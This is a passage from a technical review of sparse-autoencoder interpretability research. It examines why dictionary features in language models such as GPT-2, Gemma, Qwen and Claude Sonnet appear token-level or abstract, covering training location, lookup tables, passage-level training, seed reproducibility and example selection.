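| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. On most of their measures, the Matryoshka dictionaries stayed level or improved as they grew, while other designs often got worse. Larger dictionaries therefore lose general features mostly because of the usual training method, and the loss is avoidable.

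Small dictionaries have a different fault, which the nested design partly brings back. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that a dictionary with too few features mixes related ones together. In one experiment, they gave a dictionary a single feature to represent a general concept that sometimes occurs with a more specific one. Squared error was lowest when the feature combined both directions, with the specific one at about a quarter of the strength of the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the blended feature fires no more often than the pure one.

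One test for hedging in real models adds 64 features to a trained dictionary, continues training, and measures how far the old features move along the new directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. The innermost part of a Matryoshka dictionary is itself a small dictionary, so a Matryoshka dictionary has more hedging than a standard dictionary of the same total size. A broad feature in a small dictionary may be a real general concept, or a blend of narrower ones that the dictionary was too small to separate.

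## Where the dictionary is attached and how it is trained

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the activations of MLP neurons, while Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream. The two contain different information. At token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, the residual stream is

$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{x}_t + \sum_{k\le\ell}\left(\mathbf{a}_t^{(k)} + \mathbf{m}_t^{(k)}\right)$$

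where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the token's encoding, and $\mathbf{a}_t^{(k)}$ and $\mathbf{m}_t^{(k)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $k$. The first term is nearly the same every time the token occurs. MLP activations have no such term. They depend on the token too, but they contain only what the neurons of one layer have just computed.

### The residual stream keeps the token

A residual-stream dictionary has to rebuild $\mathbf{x}_t$ along with everything else, so its features should be more closely tied to tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured how much of the token survives in deeper layers. They ran each vocabulary item through a model, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They compared these vectors with the ones at the end of 38,000 ordinary prompts. In every model and layer they tested, the closest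 match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 vocabulary items, so a random guess would almost never be right.

Closeness here means a small angle between two vectors, and it does not measure importance. A forum post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, points out that the last few tokens reproduce most of the vector but predict text much less well than the full context does. The part of the vector that reflects the wider context can therefore be small and still matter a lot.

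A dictionary trained on the residual stream can find abstract features that several layers build jointly, whereas a dictionary for a single MLP might miss them. Most of the sampled features in Sonnet's smallest dictionary had no close counterpart among the neurons of earlier layers, which is consistent with layers building features jointly.

Results from other models suggest that the choice between the residual stream and the MLP matters less than depth. Smith's residual-stream dictionary for the six-layer Pythia-70M consisted mostly of features for single words and short combinations. But MLP dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B have features common to 15 languages, and Harrasse and colleagues found multilingual features with transcoders, which predict MLP outputs. Multilingual features therefore do not require a residual-stream dictionary, and using one does not prevent single-word features.

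These models differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare MLP and residual-stream dictionaries at the same layer of one model. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope contain suitable pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared the two locations for reproducibility rather than abstraction. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, MLP dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared more features than residual-stream dictionaries did, but this was not true in Pythia.

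### What single neurons in deep models represent

Researchers can study MLP activations through individual neurons, without a dictionary. But the studies from late 2026 that found most neurons readable mainly tested whether a neuron has one function, so a neuron for the word "the" would count as perfectly readable.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both as the name of a Gospel's author and in the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by what it adds to the output, the neuron has a single function, even though the two Johns share only a name. This is expected near the end of Llama, where many features promote particular tokens.

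Other neurons seem to respond to subject matter. Shone and Dunlap traced how models recall facts and found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they used neurons to detect harmful text. They selected the neurons by the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over the keyword search suggests that they respond to more than a few typical words. They might still respond partly to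 style, and neurons chosen for this task are not a random sample.

The neurons in the one-layer model are hard to interpret, but this may not be typical of MLPs either. Cammarata discusses InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons looked interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

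MLP activations in deep models can represent more than tokens, so the switch to the residual stream is a weak explanation for Sonnet's abstract features. If the switch affected the share of token features at all, it probably increased that share.

### How many features a single token can explain

Token features are common in residual-stream dictionaries, even well beyond the first layers. In a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

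In layer 8 of the 12-layer model, 76% of features fired on at least one token presented on its own. Dooms and Wilhelm used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each feature in ordinary text. The top prediction was right for 39% of these features, and at least one prediction was right for 66%.

Cho and colleagues found far fewer single-token features in GPT-2 than Dooms and Wilhelm did, with only 16 of their 364 beyond the first two dictionaries. Their test is strict, requiring one word to activate a feature much more strongly than any other, while Dooms and Wilhelm test whether a word can activate the feature without context. A feature for medicine could fire on "tuberculosis" alone and still respond to hundreds of other medical words, so Dooms and Wilhelm's percentages probably overstate how many features are tied to particular tokens.

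In their notes on the first 21 features of the layer-8 dictionary, Dooms and Wilhelm describe nine as responding to single words or fragments, such as "told", "recipe" and "Ste". Several others respond to groups of words, some with related meanings, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", or "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Dooms and Wilhelm marked only four of the 21 as depending on attention to earlier text.

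The *Tokenized SAEs* post gives two reasons for the large number of token features. First, the residual stream is similar to the last few tokens. In GPT-2, the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate the whole vector. Second, about 2,000 short sequences in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, may be over a million times as common as an arbitrary short sequence.

Training minimises the average error, so a small improvement on a common word can outweigh a large one on a rare concept. Consistent with this, the GPT-2 dictionaries reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

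Making the dictionary larger does not remove the problem. In a series of dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, features in the larger dictionaries responded to fewer different tokens.

### A separate vector for every token

To leave more of the dictionary free for other features, Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary item. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\ell}_v$$

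where $\boldsymbol{\ell}_v$ is the vector for the current token $v$. It starts as the activations that the model produces for this token alone, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, so a feature can still fire on a single token, but this no longer improves the reconstruction much.

In layer 8 of GPT-2, dictionaries with a lookup table needed about 25% fewer active features for the same quality of reconstruction. Fewer than 5% of their features fired strongly on any single token in isolation. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each dictionary on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics:

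| Dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dictionary with a sparsity penalty | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Dictionary with a fixed number of active features | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Public dictionary | 2.5 | Not tested |

The public dictionary scored 2.5 without a table, so other training details, or chance in a sample of 20, can change the score almost as much as a table can.

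Reducing the number of token features also did not make most of the remaining ones abstract. Of roughly the first 25 features in one dictionary with a lookup table, only one responded to an overall theme, film plots. Most of the others responded to parts of words, short phrases or particular punctuation.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to Sonnet. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that the token might matter less in larger models and deeper layers, and that a large dictionary has room for both token features and others. They reply that the token remains prominent in Gemma 2B, and that most researchers do not use dictionaries with millions of features. The second reply does not apply to Sonnet, whose dictionaries have 1 million to 34 million features.

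They also leave open whether the method works for MLPs. Trying it on the one-layer model could help explain the hundreds of features for "the". If the model represents the token and the subject separately, but the dictionary merges them, a lookup table would account for "the" and leave a single feature for each subject. If the model itself uses combined features, many of the features for "the" in particular subjects should remain.

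### Training on whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, made a larger change to the training method. They trained dictionaries on the average of the activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbf{h}_t$$

Averaging weakens any direction that appears on only a few tokens. In a passage of 128 tokens, a direction with strength 8 on one token contributes 8/128, or about 0.06, to the average, while a topic direction with strength 2 on every token contributes 2.

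The team trained three kinds of passage-level dictionary. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of the passage it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours information the two passages share, such as their topic. The language model processes the passages separately, so neither passage's activations contain information from the other. Joint-Chunk combines both tasks.

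Two ordinary dictionaries, trained on individual tokens, serve as comparisons. One, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. The other, Temporal, also encourages neighbouring tokens to activate similar features. All five dictionaries were trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B and the same billion tokens from the Pile. Each had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at once. Differences between their features therefore come from the training method or from chance variation between runs.

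To estimate how many features are abstract, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random from each dictionary. A language model examined ten passages from different documents that strongly activated each feature, without knowing which dictionary it came from, and assigned it a level:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages |
| 1 | A single rule about surface form explains at least eight |
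| 2 | One coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six |

A feature counts as high-level if it reaches level 2 and no surface rule is enough to explain it. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, markup, punctuation and the spelling of code.

Of the BatchTopK features, 17.2% passed, as did 16.8% of Temporal features, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. With 1,000 features per dictionary, the sampling error is about plus or minus two to three percentage points. Across three Joint-Chunk settings, 29.5% to 34.4% of features passed.

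About five in six features of an ordinary dictionary failed the test, even in a model with 9 billion parameters. But the test differs from the definitions of abstraction used for Sonnet. Because names count as surface rules, the Golden Gate Bridge feature might fail if all ten passages named the bridge, although it works across languages and in images. The features that failed also include some with no clear rule. The language model was not given the activation values, which may have made it harder to recognise what a feature trained on single tokens was responding to.

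Wang and colleagues also tested whether features still respond to the same kind of reasoning when the wording changes. For each of five kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle), they chose the feature in each dictionary that best distinguished it from other text. They then had a language model write new passages with the same kind of reasoning but without cue words such as "wait".

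The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the new backtracking passages, while the features from both ordinary dictionaries detected under 5%. The test was especially hard for the ordinary dictionaries, because the rewriting also removed words that had activated their features. Even so, the result suggests that training on individual tokens may partly explain why all 248 reasoning features tested by Ma and colleagues failed.

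Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages by content. Given one passage, it placed another from the same document among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the ordinary dictionaries. The paired passages had few words in common, so shared vocabulary was little help. This test used all of a dictionary's features together, so it does not show that any single feature is abstract.

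Changing the training method can evidently double the share of high-level features without changing the model. The training method is still a poor explanation for the difference between the two Anthropic studies, because both trained on individual tokens with an L1 penalty. Training on the Pile is not a sufficient explanation either, since thousands of features in the ordinary Qwen dictionaries, which were trained on the Pile, would pass the test.

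### Features that depend on the random starting point

Dictionaries trained by the same method from different random starting points differ in their features. For one MLP of Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they compared nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. A feature without a counterpart can still be easy to describe, such as one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

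Some kinds of feature are more reproducible than others. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe features from one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. They then compared the descriptions of stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, with those of unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%:

| Word in the description | Unstable features | Stable features |
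|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable features fire on words that start with "Tro" or "wr". The stable ones include features for words related to peace and calmness, reflexive pronouns, and phrases like "so as to". GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its description alone 88% of the time. The stable features are broader, but many still concern wording and grammar.

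Stable features also contribute more to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. Unstable features fire less often, but the larger number removed roughly compensates for this, so firing frequency alone does not explain the difference.

Features are often more reproducible in deeper layers. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features falls from 21.9% in layer 4 to 8.0% in layer 7 and 3.1% in layer 10. Gemma 2 2B shows a similar decline, but some Pythia dictionaries do not, and features in the medical-record model become less reproducible with depth.

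The type of dictionary has a large effect too. In layer 7 of GPT-2, 9.8% of features were unstable in a dictionary that kept 64 activations per token, compared with 0.3% in a dictionary that used an L1 penalty and had nearly the same number of active features. The L1 dictionary explained less of the variance, 83% instead of 89%. Both Anthropic studies used an L1 penalty, so chance probably affected their features less than the figures from Llama suggest.

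If the GPT-2 result also holds for Sonnet, retraining Sonnet's dictionaries would mostly replace features for narrow surface patterns, while broader features would tend to return. Sonnet's abstract features as a group would then be unlikely to result from a lucky starting point in training, though another run could still miss a particular feature, such as the one for code errors.

### What the choice of examples can explain

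How researchers select examples probably explains more than chance does. If 17% of the 12 million alive features in Sonnet's largest dictionary passed Wang and colleagues' test, about 2 million would be high-level and 10 million would not. Researchers could fill many papers with examples from those 2 million, especially if their search method tended to discard features for syntax and specific words.

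The number of features also affects how many rare ones researchers can expect to find, even if the share of rare features is the same in both models. If one feature in 10,000 represented something as striking as an error in code, the main one-layer dictionary, with 3,928 alive features, would be expected to have about 0.4 such features. The smallest Sonnet dictionary would have about 100, and the largest about 1,200.

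The 2023 team's selection had the opposite effect because it favoured scripts and formats, which simple rules can verify. The two sets of published examples therefore exaggerate the difference between typical features in the two studies. Measuring the exaggeration would require random samples from both studies, classified in the same way.

Selection can reveal only features that a dictionary already has. It does not explain what Sonnet's addition feature can distinguish or why the bridge feature responds to images, because both depend on information that Sonnet computed.

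Researchers could measure the remaining difference by applying the test used on Qwen to 1,000 random features from each Anthropic study. They would also need to check for names that stay the same in translation, so that features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge could count as abstract. Similar shares of abstract features in the two samples would mean that selection had created most of the apparent shift in typical features. A much higher share in Sonnet would mean that its typical features had changed as well.
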